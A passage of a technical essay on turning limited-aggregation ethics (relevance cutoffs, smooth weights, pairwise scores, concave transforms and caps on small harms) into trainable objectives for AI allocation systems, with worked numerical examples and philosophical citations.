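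The verdict no longer holds if every claim has a positive cost, as Beckers and colleagues also note in discussing an argument by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. They use weights of exactly zero, but for small probabilities rather than small severities. In one example, driving at 80% of the speed limit would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, yet most people want a driverless car that travels at the limit. An expected-harm calculation favours the slower car, but giving the tiny probabilities zero weight reverses the result. Because Beckers and colleagues aim to describe how people choose, their example is a precedent for the mathematics, not a moral defence of ignoring small claims.

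The cubic step still has an abrupt break in one sense. A claim of 0.051 gets a small positive weight and a claim of 0.05 gets none, so one person with the first claim outweighs any number of people with the second. Strict priority does not have to create such a break between neighbouring harms, though its opponents often argue that it does. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) shows this using a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Then in the sequence of one stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds, no item is worse than any number of the item just before it.

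A separable objective cannot reproduce this pattern because it scores each harm alone and adds the scores. If three seconds of torment outweigh any number of stubbed toes, a stubbed toe must have a score of zero, and one second of torment would then outweigh any number of them too. Within this family of objectives, the designer must either give up the "no number" verdict or accept a break in the scoring function somewhere on the severity scale.

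### The weight as uncertainty about the cutoff

The cutoff of 0.1 is a stipulation, and a designer may want the weight to reflect doubt about it. Paulus and colleagues interpret a soft comparison as the probability that the hard comparison is true. Under this interpretation, w(s) is the probability that the correct cutoff is at or below s, and h(s) is the expected cost under the hard rule.

On that interpretation, a logistic weight with τ = 0.0062 implies great confidence about the cutoff, since it corresponds to a distribution of possible cutoffs centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The survey evidence is far too weak to justify that confidence, because it doesn't rule out even a cutoff of 0.04. A less certain designer might choose τ = 0.03, but then 28,000 headaches would count as much as one death.

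When the designer is unsure of the cutoff, the shape of the distribution's tails matters more than its spread. Suppose the designer considers every cutoff between 0.05 and 0.15 equally likely and all others impossible. The weight is then the libraries' straight-line step, and no number of headaches outweighs a death. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives an N* of about 500,000, because it assigns a small probability to cutoffs below 0.001, including negative cutoffs, which make no sense. The logistic misstates the view of a designer who is certain that headaches are irrelevant to a death, but if the designer sees a small chance that they count, a finite N* follows from taking expected costs.

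Another interpretation treats relevance as a matter of degree. *Many valued logic sequence arguments value theory* examines arguments that move from torture to mild headaches through many similar harms, using logics in which a statement can be partly true. Under the log-severity weight, the statement that a broken finger is relevant to a death might be true to degree 0.06. Counting the finger at 6% of its severity requires a further moral assumption, that severity should be multiplied by degree of truth, and the designer would have to defend that assumption separately.

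### Restoring a small weight for minor claims

Like the hard objective, the cubic step fails the fourth verdict completely. Instead of writing a separate rule for cases with only minor claims, the designer can add a small floor, ε, to the weight:

h(s) = s · (ε + (1 − ε) · g(s)),

where g is the cubic step. Setting ε to 1.16 × 10⁻⁷ gives the same N* for headaches as the logistic at τ = 0.0062, about 8.6 billion. The N* for broken fingers is 172 million, against the logistic's 64,000, and the peak marginal weight is 2.3, against 4.6. Below the band, cost is also exactly proportional to severity, so a headache twice as strong counts twice as much.

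If a finite N* is acceptable, the floor is therefore the better choice on each of these measures. Both the floor and the logistic give up the "no number" verdict, and both let a sore throat break a tie between two lives, which Kamm rejects. Both also have a tiny slope below the band, which makes training harder.

### Setting the cutoff, width and shape

The population that a system serves determines how much protection it needs. The following procedure starts from that number.

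1. Estimate N, the largest number of minor claims that the objective will ever add up against one grave claim. If the objective sums costs over a year of decisions, N is the number of claims in the year, which may be far larger than the number of people.

2. Apply the weight to each person's running total of losses, not to each loss separately. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) quotes Derek Parfit's argument against always giving one person an extra year of life in preference to giving any number of others an extra minute. A year contains about half a million minutes. If a million people each receive the year in turn, and everyone else forgoes a minute every time, each person gains one year and forgoes nearly two. A larger N* does nothing to prevent this.

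3. Place θ between the most severe harm that the specification excludes and the least severe harm that it includes. Leave room for errors in the severity estimates. In the running example, the cubic step excludes broken fingers only because 0.05 is exactly at the edge of the band. If an evaluator scores a finger at 0.06, its N* falls from infinity to about 600.

4. Decide whether the verdict must hold for any number of minor claims or only for numbers up to N. If it must hold for any number, the tail has to be exactly zero, and the designer also needs a rule for cases with only minor claims. If it only has to hold up to N, the cubic step with a floor ε no greater than 1/(s · N) will do for excluded claims below the band.

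5. If a logistic weight is preferable for other reasons, choose τ no larger than (θ − s) / ln(s · N − 1). This comes from setting the critical number equal to N and solving for τ. For headaches, the formula applies once N exceeds 2,000, and at 1,000 or below a plain sum already protects the death.

6. Repeat the calculation for every kind of harm that the specification excludes, and use the smallest τ. Then check that the least severe included harm still has a weight near 1 and that the peak marginal weight is tolerable.

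For headaches alone, with θ = 0.1, the fifth step gives:

| Largest number of headaches | Largest suitable τ | Peak marginal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0215 | 1.9 |
| 10 million | 0.0107 | 2.9 |
| 8.6 billion | 0.0062 | 4.6 |

A hospital can therefore use a much gentler curve than a global health programme. But adding milder or graver ailments to the list changes how gentle the curve can be. At 8.6 billion claims, keeping sprains at 0.01 from outweighing a death requires τ = 0.0049. Doing the same for broken fingers requires τ = 0.0025, which raises the peak above 10. A zero tail or a floor is a better way to exclude broken fingers at that scale.

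With a zero tail, the width of the band takes the place of τ. If the weight is 0 up to severity a and 1 from severity b, the peak marginal weight is at least b/(b − a), so a wider band distorts less. Stretching the cubic band to run from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers its peak from 2.3 to 1.9, and lost limbs still count in full. But the midpoint moves to 0.175, and the weight of a claim of 0.15 falls from 1 to about 0.35. The designer has to decide whether the specification was meant to protect claims of that size.

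Whatever the choice, the designer should publish N* and marginal weight as curves over the whole severity scale, calculated from the formula rather than by adding up simulated headaches, which can mislead an auditor. Under the logistic at τ = 0.0062, one headache adds about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the total, and 32-bit arithmetic, common in machine learning, keeps only about seven significant digits. If a program adds headaches one at a time to a total that already includes a death, the total will never change, even after ten billion headaches.

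## Smoothing a cutoff that depends on the strongest competing claim

The weights in the last section encode an absolute cutoff, but Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC) uses a relative one, so a broken finger may count against a lost limb but not against a death. The obvious way to encode this is to divide each severity by the strongest one, m, before applying the logistic weight:

C = Σ sᵢ · σ((sᵢ/m − θ)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

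The cutoff θ is now a ratio, so with θ = 0.1 a claim has to be at least about a tenth as strong as the strongest one to count. Unfortunately, this objective can improve when the worst-off person becomes worse off.

### The smooth maximum

The ordinary maximum has a kink wherever two people tie for the strongest claim. A common smooth replacement is the log-sum-exp function,

m = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βsᵢ).

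Exponentials magnify differences, so when β is large the strongest claim dominates the sum. The logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. The slope of m with respect to each severity is that person's share of the sum of exponentials. With n claims, m is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most ln(n)/β.

That excess grows with the number of claims. With 1,000 broken fingers of severity 0.05 and no other claims, m is 0.74 instead of 0.05 at β = 10, so each finger is only 7% as strong as the supposed strongest claim. The fingers count for 0.26 in total instead of 50, although nobody has a stronger claim. A million headaches reduce each other's weight in the same way even at β = 100, and β has to reach about 2,100 before they count nearly in full.

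Taking the log-sum-exp of the log severities and then exponentiating avoids most of this. The result is the p-norm, m = (Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p), which doubles when every severity doubles, as a relative cutoff requires. With p = 12, 8.6 billion equal headaches raise m to only 6.7 times the severity of one headache, and each headache keeps a weight above 0.99.

### A slope with the wrong sign

Suppose one person has a claim of severity 1 and everyone else's claim is far weaker, so that m is practically equal to 1. If that person's claim grows slightly, their own term in C grows at a rate of 1. But m grows too, which makes every other claim relatively weaker and lowers its weight. The slope for the strongest claim is therefore

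1 − Σ rᵢ² wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/τ,

where rᵢ = sᵢ/m is another person's relative severity, wᵢ is their weight, and the sum leaves out the strongest claim. For a claim exactly at the cutoff, r is 0.1 and w is 1/2. At τ = 0.0062, the width that protected a death from 8.6 billion headaches, each such claim contributes −0.01 × 0.25/0.0062, or about −0.40. Three of them bring the slope to −0.21, and the objective then improves when the worst-off person gets worse.

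The effect is large when more people are near the cutoff. If 30 people have claims of 0.1 and one patient has a claim of 0.9, C is 3.47, and it falls to 2.50 if the patient dies.

Widening the transition helps only a little. The sign reverses once the number of claims at the cutoff exceeds 4τ/θ², so preventing a reversal with 100 such claims requires τ = 0.25. At that width, a headache competing with a death keeps 40% of its weight, and the cutoff has practically disappeared.

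The effect can also occur when no claims are near the cutoff. With m set to the true maximum, a thousand broken fingers of severity 0.05 cost 50 on their own. Adding one dying person reduces each finger's weight from 1 to 0.0003. The fingers then cost 0.016 and the death costs 1, for a total of about 1.02. Because this is less than 50, an optimiser that can choose between these outcomes will let the person die.

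The hard version of the same rule already has this problem, since it falls from 50 to 1 when the death is added. Smoothing only turns part of that fall into a gradient that training can follow.

### Claims in the same outcome do not compete

C goes wrong here because it encodes ARC incorrectly. Under ARC, claims compete only when the allocator cannot satisfy them together, but C compares all the claims that one outcome leaves unmet. Suppose one plan leaves 1,000 broken fingers untreated, and another leaves the same fingers untreated and also lets someone die. The people with broken fingers fare the same under both plans, so only the person who could die has anything at stake in the choice. The first plan is therefore better under ARC.

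Part of the difficulty, however, comes from ARC itself, because, as Tomlin points out, "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. Anchor by Strength requires a claim to be strong enough relative to the strongest claim on either side, while Anchor by Competition requires this only relative to the strongest claim on the other side.

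Tomlin's lifeboat case is an objection to Anchor by Strength, and it holds with the running example's severities. A crew can save 100 people from broken fingers or ten people from losing a limb. Broken fingers are relevant to a lost limb (0.05/0.3 = 0.17), so the first group has the larger total, 5 to 3, and the crew heads for it. The crew then learns that someone in the first group is dying. Broken fingers are irrelevant to a death, so the first group's total falls to 1, below the second group's 3, and the crew must turn the boat around. Tomlin takes this to violate the Principle of Addition, that merely adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less choiceworthy against a fixed alternative, because the dying person's claim has made their own group less worth saving. The wrong-sign slope is a continuous version of this violation.

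### Blocking the gradient through the maximum

A quick fix is to apply a stop-gradient instruction to m in the automatic differentiation software. The instruction leaves the value of m unchanged but makes the software treat m as a constant when it computes slopes. The strongest claim then has a slope of 1, however many people are near the cutoff.

The resulting updates may not be the gradient of any function. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) warns that such updates can loop indefinitely, though it also identifies a class of losses for which they converge. With two parameters, one test is to differentiate each parameter's update with respect to the other parameter. If the updates are the gradient of a single function, the two derivatives are equal. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) applies this test to a two-parameter training rule, finds that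 the rule fails, and compares the rule to a two-player game.

C with a blocked gradient also fails the test. Changing a claim at the cutoff leaves the strongest claim's slope at 1, but raising the strongest claim from 1 changes the slope for the claim at the cutoff at a rate of −8.1.

This can produce false progress. Suppose the strongest claim is 1 and a weaker one is 0.09. The weaker claim rises to 0.1, the stronger falls to 0.9, the weaker falls back to 0.09, and the stronger returns to 1. Both claims are back where they started, but the changes, each multiplied by its blocked slope, add up to −0.0057, which counts as an improvement. Whether training would follow such a loop depends on how helping one person affects the others.

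A more serious objection is that the repair does not change the value of C. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps in a model's reasoning, blocks the gradient through its weights and notes that the overall loss and its best solutions stay the same. That is good if the best solutions are the right ones, but in C the 1,000 broken fingers still count for 50 alone and 1.02 alongside a death. A designer who picks the best-scoring of several trained systems will therefore pick the one that lets the person die. Reinforcement learning that uses the score as a reward has the same problem, because it does not need the slope of m.

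### Comparing options in pairs

A more faithful repair scores two options against each other. For options A and B, let a person's claim c be the difference in their severity between the two. The score is

D(A, B) = Σ cᵢ · σ((cᵢ/m_B − θ)/τ) − Σ cⱼ · σ((cⱼ/m_A − θ)/τ).

The first sum runs over people who do better under A, and the second over people who do better under B. Here m_A and m_B are the smooth maximums of the claims on A's side and B's side, respectively. A positive score favours A. If nobody does better under B, the designer has to replace m_B = 0 with a tiny positive number so that unopposed claims count in full.

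This is Anchor by Competition, which is also how Mann reads ARC. It removes the wrong sign. Strengthening a claim on A's side raises the first sum and can also raise m_A, which makes the claims on B's side less relevant and lowers the second sum. Both effects favour A. In the lifeboat case, the fingers still compete only with lost limbs, so the first group's lead grows from 2 to 3 when the dying person joins it.

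Tomlin also gives a counterexample to this reading. Four lost limbs outweigh one death by 1.2 to 1. Five people with broken fingers are then added to the side with the death, and a billion people with broken fingers are added to the side with the limbs. The five count because they compete with lost limbs, and they raise the total on the death's side to 1.25. The billion add nothing to the other side because they compete with a death. Under this reading, the allocator should therefore switch to saving the dying person and helping the five.

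Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, regards results of this kind as devastating. They violate a principle that Hart takes from Aart van Gils and Tomlin, that a group cannot become less choiceworthy when it gains more claims than its rival, all of equal strength. The smooth score reduces the problem, because at τ = 0.0062 each of the billion fingers keeps a weight of 0.0003, and about 3,200 of them are enough to cancel the switch. The last section described the finite critical number as a departure from partial aggregation, but here it prevents a verdict that few people would accept.

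### Cycles

Pairwise scores cannot always be turned into a ranking. Suppose an allocator can save one person from death, four people from losing a limb, or 30 people from broken fingers. Saving the limbs beats preventing the death by 0.2, and saving the fingers beats saving the limbs by 0.3. But broken fingers are irrelevant when compared with a death, so preventing the death beats saving the fingers by almost exactly 1. No objective that gives each option a single score can reproduce these three results. A training procedure that always moves to the option that won the latest comparison would cycle through the three forever, recording a gain of 1.5 each time.

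Privitera (2017) objects in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that ARC requires this cyclic pattern of choice. The objection draws on the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences pays a little for each exchange and ends up where they began, but poorer. Privitera adds that if morality requires people to make moderate sacrifices to do the right thing, ARC would sometimes require them to make unnecessary ones.

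Voorhoeve replies that the description of an option should include what the allocator gives up. Treating broken fingers when someone could have been saved from death is a different option from treating them when nobody is dying, so the three results never form a cycle over the same options. Privitera argues that this reply fails. Tomlin finds the defenders' replies convincing and notes that even a utilitarian should accept cycles in what one ought to choose, if who loses to whom affects how unhappy people are. However, van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, concludes that any view based on relevance works only when no more than two groups compete. Van Gils suggests that followers of Scanlon should prefer a theory that can handle any number of groups, even though it gives up Scanlon's verdict about the World Cup.

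If a designer tries to avoid cycles by comparing every policy with one fixed allocation, and that allocation helps nobody, no claims compete with the policy's and every weight is 1. The score is then a plain sum, so curing 1,001 headaches scores higher than saving a life.

Comparing each policy with the one before it, a natural choice when training in small steps, is no better. Suppose each step adds 0.001 to one patient's severity and cures two headaches. The patient's loss in that step is no greater than a headache, so the headaches are relevant and outweigh it. After 1,000 steps, the patient is dead and 2,000 people have been spared a headache. Mann raises a similar problem for defining claims in a way that splits a person's claim to life into small increments. If the person could be left at any of 100 levels of health, each increment is only as strong as a headache, and a million headaches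 outweigh the person's life.

### A reference set by the menu

Voorhoeve's own way of handling more than two options suggests another repair. He compares each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it anywhere in the set of available options, often called the menu. The designer can identify this strongest competing claim before the system acts, from what people stand to lose, so it does not change with the system's parameters and no gradient passes through it. Each decision then has an ordinary objective. In the example with two plans, the death is at stake under both, so the penalty for the fingers is 0.016 either way, and letting the person die adds a penalty of 1.

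The drawback is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. When the allocator could help any of the three groups, the dying person's claim makes the finger claims irrelevant, and the allocator saves the limbs. If the dying person cannot be saved, the finger claims become relevant and outweigh the limb claims. Critics ask why an allocator should check whether it can save someone it will not save either way.

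Voorhoeve answers with an example. You may decline to house an asylum seeker in your spare room because it would disrupt your life. Then an old acquaintance to whom you owe a favour asks to stay. You may not refuse merely to avoid the disruption, but you may give the room to the asylum seeker, since the disruption would then do much more good. The acquaintance's request rules out keeping the room empty, even if the acquaintance does not get the room. Voorhoeve argues that respect for a dying person can similarly rule out treating minor harms instead, without requiring that this person be the one saved.

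Mann finds this convincing as a defence of ARC's consistency but rejects ARC's verdicts in other cases. Suppose we can save one person from death, save ten limbs, or save nine limbs and 100 fingers. If relevance is judged against the strongest claim in any option, here the death, the fingers count for nothing, so saving ten limbs beats saving nine limbs and 100 fingers. But saving nine limbs already outweighs preventing the death, and the fingers ought to count when comparing the two options that save limbs. Mann concludes that a claim can be relevant to one alternative and irrelevant to another within a single choice.

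That view brings the cycles back, and philosophers have proposed different ways to choose from them. According to Mann, Brown would allow any option in a cycle. Mann objects that treating the fingers is as wrong here as when preventing the death is the only alternative. Mann's own rule is to choose the option that keeps the most weight against the option that beats it. The death still counts for 1 against the limbs, the limbs for 1.2 against the fingers, and the fingers for nothing against the death, so the allocator should save the limbs.

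| Rule | All three groups can be helped | The dying person cannot be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Fingers | Fingers |
| Reference set by the menu (Voorhoeve) | Limbs | Fingers |
| Any option in the cycle (Brown) | Any of the three | Fingers |
| Most left against the option that wins (Mann) | Limbs | Fingers |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.1 | Limbs | Limbs |

Mann's rule gives the same answers as Voorhoeve's in this table, and it handles the case with nine limbs better. But it compares every pair of options, which means 1,225 comparisons for a menu of 50. This is manageable when choosing among a few plans, but not when an allocation can vary continuously. Gradients also don't pass through the rule, because it depends on first determining which option beats which. The dispute continues, and Mann (2026) has since defended and extended the relevance view in a doctoral thesis.

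The designer also has to specify which choices count as one decision, because grouping them differently can reverse the result. Suppose one hospital chooses between a death and four lost limbs, and another between ten lost limbs and 100 broken fingers. Separately, the four limbs outweigh the death by 1.2 to 1, and the fingers outweigh the ten limbs by 5 to 3. If an administrator merges the choices, so that the allocator must help either both losing groups or both winning groups, the death makes the fingers irrelevant and the losing groups now win by 4 to 1.2. Hart shows that every view of this type has such reversals, and compares them to a football team whose players are individually weaker but play better together. A separable objective never produces them, because it adds up the same scores however the choices are grouped. With a cutoff that depends on the strongest competing claim, sampling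 claims in small batches during training can unintentionally change which claim that is.

### Irrelevant claims as tie-breakers

A claim too weak to compete with a claim to be saved from death might still break a tie between two such claims. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, uses this possibility to distinguish global from local relevance. Under global relevance, a claim is ignored if it is irrelevant to the strongest competing claim. Under local relevance, it can still count against weaker claims, or once the stronger claims have balanced out. Van Gils and Tomlin's version of local relevance matches claims in sequence. Once other claims have matched the strongest, the strongest remaining claim becomes the new standard of relevance.

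Hart assumes that a lost hand is slightly too weak to be relevant to a death. In Hart's view, a sore throat should not break a tie between two lives, 100 lost hands should, and 100 lost hands should not outweigh a life on their own. Global relevance wrongly prevents the hands from breaking the tie, while local relevance wrongly lets the sore throat break it. Hart proposes a hybrid with two kinds of relevance, one for competing with a claim and a weaker one for breaking ties.

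A logistic weight comes close to this without a second rule. Suppose Hart's lost hand is a claim of 0.08, just below the cutoff, and the sore throat is a claim of 0.001. At τ = 0.0062, the 100 hands add 0.31, which is enough to break a tie but not to outweigh a death. The sore throat adds about one ten-billionth. If the allocator treats any difference below, say, 0.0001 as a tie and tosses a coin, all three verdicts match Hart's. This works only for moderate numbers, because about 330 lost hands would outweigh the death, and Hart holds that no number should.

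### A fixed reference severity

The simplest repair is to replace m with a constant, such as the severity of a death. This gives the absolute objective from the last section. Its slopes all have the right sign, it cannot produce a cycle, and unchosen options make no difference.

This repair also has philosophical support. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, argue that the objections to ARC arise because it compares claims with one another, and they propose a threshold that does not depend on competing claims. They illustrate where it might lie with Liao's theory of the conditions people need to pursue basic activities such as relationships, knowledge and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger are above the threshold, and liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. A mild headache is above it if caused by a brain tumour and below it if caused by eating ice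 cream too quickly. An evaluator that gives every headache 0.001 would treat these two headaches alike.

A fixed reference loses the appeal of the relative cutoff. Broken fingers no longer count against a lost limb, although seven broken fingers would outweigh one lost limb in a plain sum. When all the claims are below the threshold, Liao and Lim prefer to let the allocator help either side, so it could cure one headache and leave a million others untreated. A designer who wants headaches to count in full here, as the fourth verdict requires, needs the small floor from the last section.

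A fixed reference has a less obvious drawback, which a menu-based reference shares. Once a claim counts as grave, every small part of it does too. Mann describes a choice between a tiny improvement for one very badly off person and much larger benefits for a million others. The million lose if a third option makes the badly off person's whole shortfall the standard of relevance. In the running example, suppose the system can reduce one patient's severity from 0.901 to 0.9, an improvement worth about one headache, by leaving other people with broken fingers. With the reference fixed at 1 and τ = 0.0062, it would accept up to 63 broken fingers to do so. With the pairwise score, it would not accept even one, because the patient has only 0.001 at stake.

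A designer can combine the two by training on a reference that is fixed for each decision, then using D to compare the chosen allocation with a sample of alternatives. If an alternative wins by a wide margin, that is a reason to review the case. Some of these flags will be unavoidable, since in a cycle every option loses to another, but an auditor can recognise them by checking whether the winning alternative also loses to some other option.

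## Steeply concave transforms and caps on total small harm

A relevance cutoff depends on the size of each claim. Economists have an older way to favour the people with most to lose without a cutoff. They apply a concave transform to each person's level of well-being, which favours the worse off, and add up the results. The sum is smooth, so gradient training can use it directly. Another approach leaves individual scores unchanged and caps the total for small harms. A cap can ensure that no number of headaches outweighs a death, which no concave transform can do.

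### The Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak transforms

Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, discusses the two best-known families. With w for a person's well-being, they are

Atkinson: f(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

Kolm-Pollak: f(w) = −exp(−βw), with β > 0.

The system maximises the sum of f(w) over everyone. Larger values of γ and β give more priority to the worse off. Under the Atkinson transform, a person's marginal weight is w^(−γ), so at γ = 2 someone half as well off has four times the weight.

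Suppose a healthy person has a well-being of 100, death takes them to 1, and a headache takes them to 99.9. The value for death must be above 0 because an Atkinson transform with γ of 1 or more falls to minus infinity at 0. If losing a limb reduces well-being by 30% as much as death does, it takes them to 70.3.

| γ | Headaches equal to one death | Lost limbs equal to one death | Marginal weight at 1 relative to 100 |
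|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4,600 | 13 | 100 |
| 2 | 99,000 | 234 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 5 million | 9,800 | 1 million |
| 4.755 | 8.6 billion | 12 million | 3.2 billion |

The last row gives the same protection against headaches as the logistic weight with τ = 0.0062, but it takes 12 million lost limbs to equal a death, compared with 3.3 under the logistic weight. A lost limb is worth about 300 headaches in the first row and 730 in the last, so the transform hardly separates limbs from headaches. It protects the dying person by shrinking the weight of every lesser harm. The first verdict, that enough lost limbs outweigh a death, still holds, but a hospital is unlikely ever to face that many.

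A Kolm-Pollak transform does somewhat better. With β = 0.191, it also equates one death with about 8.6 billion headaches, but with only about 570,000 lost limbs.

The two families also respond differently to the well-being scale. Atkinson rankings depend only on ratios of well-being, so they stay the same when every level is multiplied by ten. But the results are very sensitive to how close death is to zero. Putting death at 0.1 instead of 1 raises the number of headaches at γ = 2 from 99,000 to about a million. The same change raises the Kolm-Pollak number by only about a fifth, but the designer has to adjust β whenever the units change.

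### Headaches of the badly off

Like Sakamoto's threshold rule, both transforms respond to how badly off people are, and not directly to how much they stand to lose. Suppose a headache takes someone from 2 to 1.9. The number of such headaches needed to match the death of a healthy person falls from 990 at γ = 0 to 90 at γ = 1 and 38 at γ = 2. At γ = 2, a single one also outweighs six limbs lost by healthy people. Giving more priority to the worse off can therefore make it easier for small harms to outweigh large ones.

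A prioritarian may welcome some of this, and Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC) also strengthens the claims of badly off people. But ARC can still exclude a claim as irrelevant, which a concave transform cannot do.

The designer could remove the effect by scoring everyone as if they would be at 100 with help. Each person's penalty would then depend only on severity, and would rise faster as severity increased. It would behave much like the power function s³ considered earlier, which reduces the weight of lost limbs as well as headaches.

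### Bounded prioritarianism

Nojoumian concludes that no form of prioritarianism can fully accommodate partial aggregation. Lexical versions, which give the worse off strict priority, imply what the philosopher Matthew Adler calls Absolute Priority. Suppose three people have well-being levels of 20, 40 and 40, and 30 is enough for a decent life. A lexical view ranks giving 0.1 to the first person above giving 100 to each of the others.

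Continuous versions of prioritarianism, which add up transformed well-being, imply that Numbers Win. Every small loss lowers the total, so enough small losses to better-off people outweigh any large harm to someone worse off. A theorem by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, which Nojoumian cites, extends the dilemma beyond prioritarianism.

Adler thinks Absolute Priority is the worse of the two and accepts that numbers win. Nojoumian agrees but argues that a prioritarian can still avoid a related result, Large Benefits Win, in which a large enough benefit to a fixed group outweighs any harm to someone worse off. This requires a transform that is bounded above, meaning f(w) never exceeds some ceiling c. If n people gain and the worst off of them starts at w, their combined gain cannot exceed n(c − f(w)). Losses have no such limit, so some harms are too large for any benefits to those n people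 to outweigh.

Every Kolm-Pollak transform is bounded in this way, but an Atkinson transform is bounded only when γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1, one person's rise from 100 to 10,000 exactly balances another's fall from 100 to 1. At γ = 2, the same fall subtracts 0.99 from the total, while a person who starts at 100 can't add more than 0.01, whatever they receive. Benefits to 99 people at 100 therefore can't make up for the fall, however large they are. If 100 people gained equally, each would have to reach 10,000 to offset it.

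Nojoumian defends the bound by arguing that the usual reasons for limiting aggregation, such as fairness or the idea that some benefits are irrelevant to a grave harm, apply to large benefits as well as to large numbers of people. Some philosophers distrust intuitions about huge numbers of people, but that doubt does not apply to a case with two people. Nojoumian admits that it could extend to intuitions about huge quantities of well-being, but replies that the verdict also follows from judgments about small quantities.

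The bound does not help in the running example, though. Everyone in that example is at 100 if helped, so nobody can receive an enormous benefit, and the danger comes entirely from the number of headaches. The bound matters more for a system that also distributes gains, such as one that divides a budget between treating illness and making healthy people richer.

### What small trade-offs imply about large ones

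The judgments about small quantities come from *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022). Nebel and Stefánsson regard these judgments as a problem for prioritarians, and they prove that a modest preference for equality in small trade-offs can force an extreme one in large trade-offs.

Suppose an objective always refuses to take half a unit from one person to give a full unit to another who is equally well off. Consider the value it assigns to each unit above 100.

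1. Because it refuses the trade at 101, the unit from 101 to 102 must be worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101.
2. Because the transform is concave, that half unit is worth at most half of the unit from 100 to 101.
3. The unit from 101 to 102 is therefore worth less than half of the unit before it, and the same reasoning applies to every later unit.

The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so all possible gains above 100 have a limited total value. They cannot make up for even a one-unit loss to someone else at 100.

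Milder preferences have similar consequences. If an objective scores taking 0.9 units from one person to give another 1 unit as a worsening at every level of well-being, it must also score taking 8 units as a worsening, however large the gain. Restricting the preference to levels up to 100 avoids infinities but still gives strange results. If the objective scores taking 0.75 units for a gain of 1 as a worsening at every level up to 100, it must rank everyone being at 75 above half of them being at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million.

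The same thing happens with the Atkinson transform in the running example. At γ = 3, taking 0.98 from one person at 100 to give 1 to another lowers the objective, which seems reasonable. But taking 30 from one of them also lowers it, however much the other gains. Losing a limb counts as a loss of 29.7, which is also just over the largest loss that a gain to the other person can offset. A designer who raises γ to keep a crowd's headaches from outweighing a serious harm to one person therefore also changes many choices that don't involve a crowd.

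Nebel and Stefánsson suspect that the problem comes from adding up separately weighted lives, though they say they have no decisive argument against someone who accepts the extreme results. Nojoumian treats the same theorem as support for bounded transforms, because only they can express the small preferences when the ranking depends on ratios. The disagreement depends on whether it is absurd to refuse an unlimited gain for one person because it would cause a moderate loss to another. Either way, extrapolating from people's answers about small trade-offs is an unsafe way to set γ, so the designer should also calculate what the chosen value implies at the largest stakes the system will face.

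### Capping the total

The finite critical number of every smooth surrogate so far depends on adding up separate scores. A cap on the total gives up that assumption. Let S be the combined severity of all the small harms, and replace S in the objective with

B(1 − exp(−S/B)).

The capped total is close to S, the sum of the small harms, when S is small, and approaches the cap B as S grows. Graver harms are not capped and add up as usual. If a death counts as a harm of 1 and B is no greater than 1, no number of headaches outweighs a death, however large the population.

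The cap also does well on the other verdicts. Lost limbs keep their full weight, so four of them still outweigh a death. When only headaches are at stake, the capped total rises whenever S does, so unlike the hard objective L and the cubic step, it ranks allocations exactly as a plain sum would.

With B = 0.5, the figures are:

| Headaches | Plain sum | Capped total | Weight of one more headache, relative to the first |
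|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.000000002 |

After 10,000 headaches, each further one adds almost nothing to the transformed total. Beyond about 52,000, the slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and gradient training again has no slope to follow. The designer can use a curve whose slope falls more slowly, such as BS/(B + S), which has the same ceiling but still gives the next headache a relative weight of 0.002 after 10,000.

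Nojoumian raises a more basic objection to proposals of this kind, which Nojoumian finds in work by Erik Carlson and by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach. They make the value of helping one person depend on how many others need help, so saving one person matters less if millions are in danger than if hundreds are. Leaving deaths outside the cap avoids the worst version of this problem, but it remains for everyone whose harm is under the cap. For example, a broken finger counts for almost nothing if 10,000 other people have headaches under the same cap.

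People unaffected by a decision can still change its result. Suppose the system can either save one limb or prevent 500 headaches. If nobody else has a headache, the 500 headaches would add 0.32 to the harm score and losing the limb would add 0.30, so the system prevents the headaches. If 1,000 other people have headaches that nobody can treat, the same 500 would add only 0.04, so the system saves the limb.

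B also determines whether small harms can outweigh serious harms short of death. At B = 0.5, 459 headaches outweigh a lost limb, and B must be 0.3 or less to ensure that no number of headaches does. B also limits the risk of death that the system will accept to prevent small harms. At B = 0.5, a system that minimises expected cost will accept a 40% chance of one death to prevent 1,000 headaches, because their capped cost is 0.43. Setting B to 0.001 reduces the maximum acceptable risk to one in a thousand, but the second headache then counts for only 37% as much as the first.

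Finally, the guarantee covers only the total that the designer caps. A hospital that starts a new total each day could let a year of headaches count for as much as 182 deaths. The same happens if training software calculates the cap separately for each small batch of cases.

The designer still has to decide which harms the cap covers, and a sharp line at θ would bring back the jump that smoothing was meant to remove. The designer can avoid this by splitting each claim using the cubic step g from the section on sigmoidal weights. The part s · g(s) stays outside the cap, and the rest, s · (1 − g(s)), goes inside. When there are few small harms, every claim has a marginal weight close to 1. As small harms accumulate, the marginal weights approach those of the cubic step alone, including its peak of 2.3 near the cutoff.

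### Experiments with soft maximin agents

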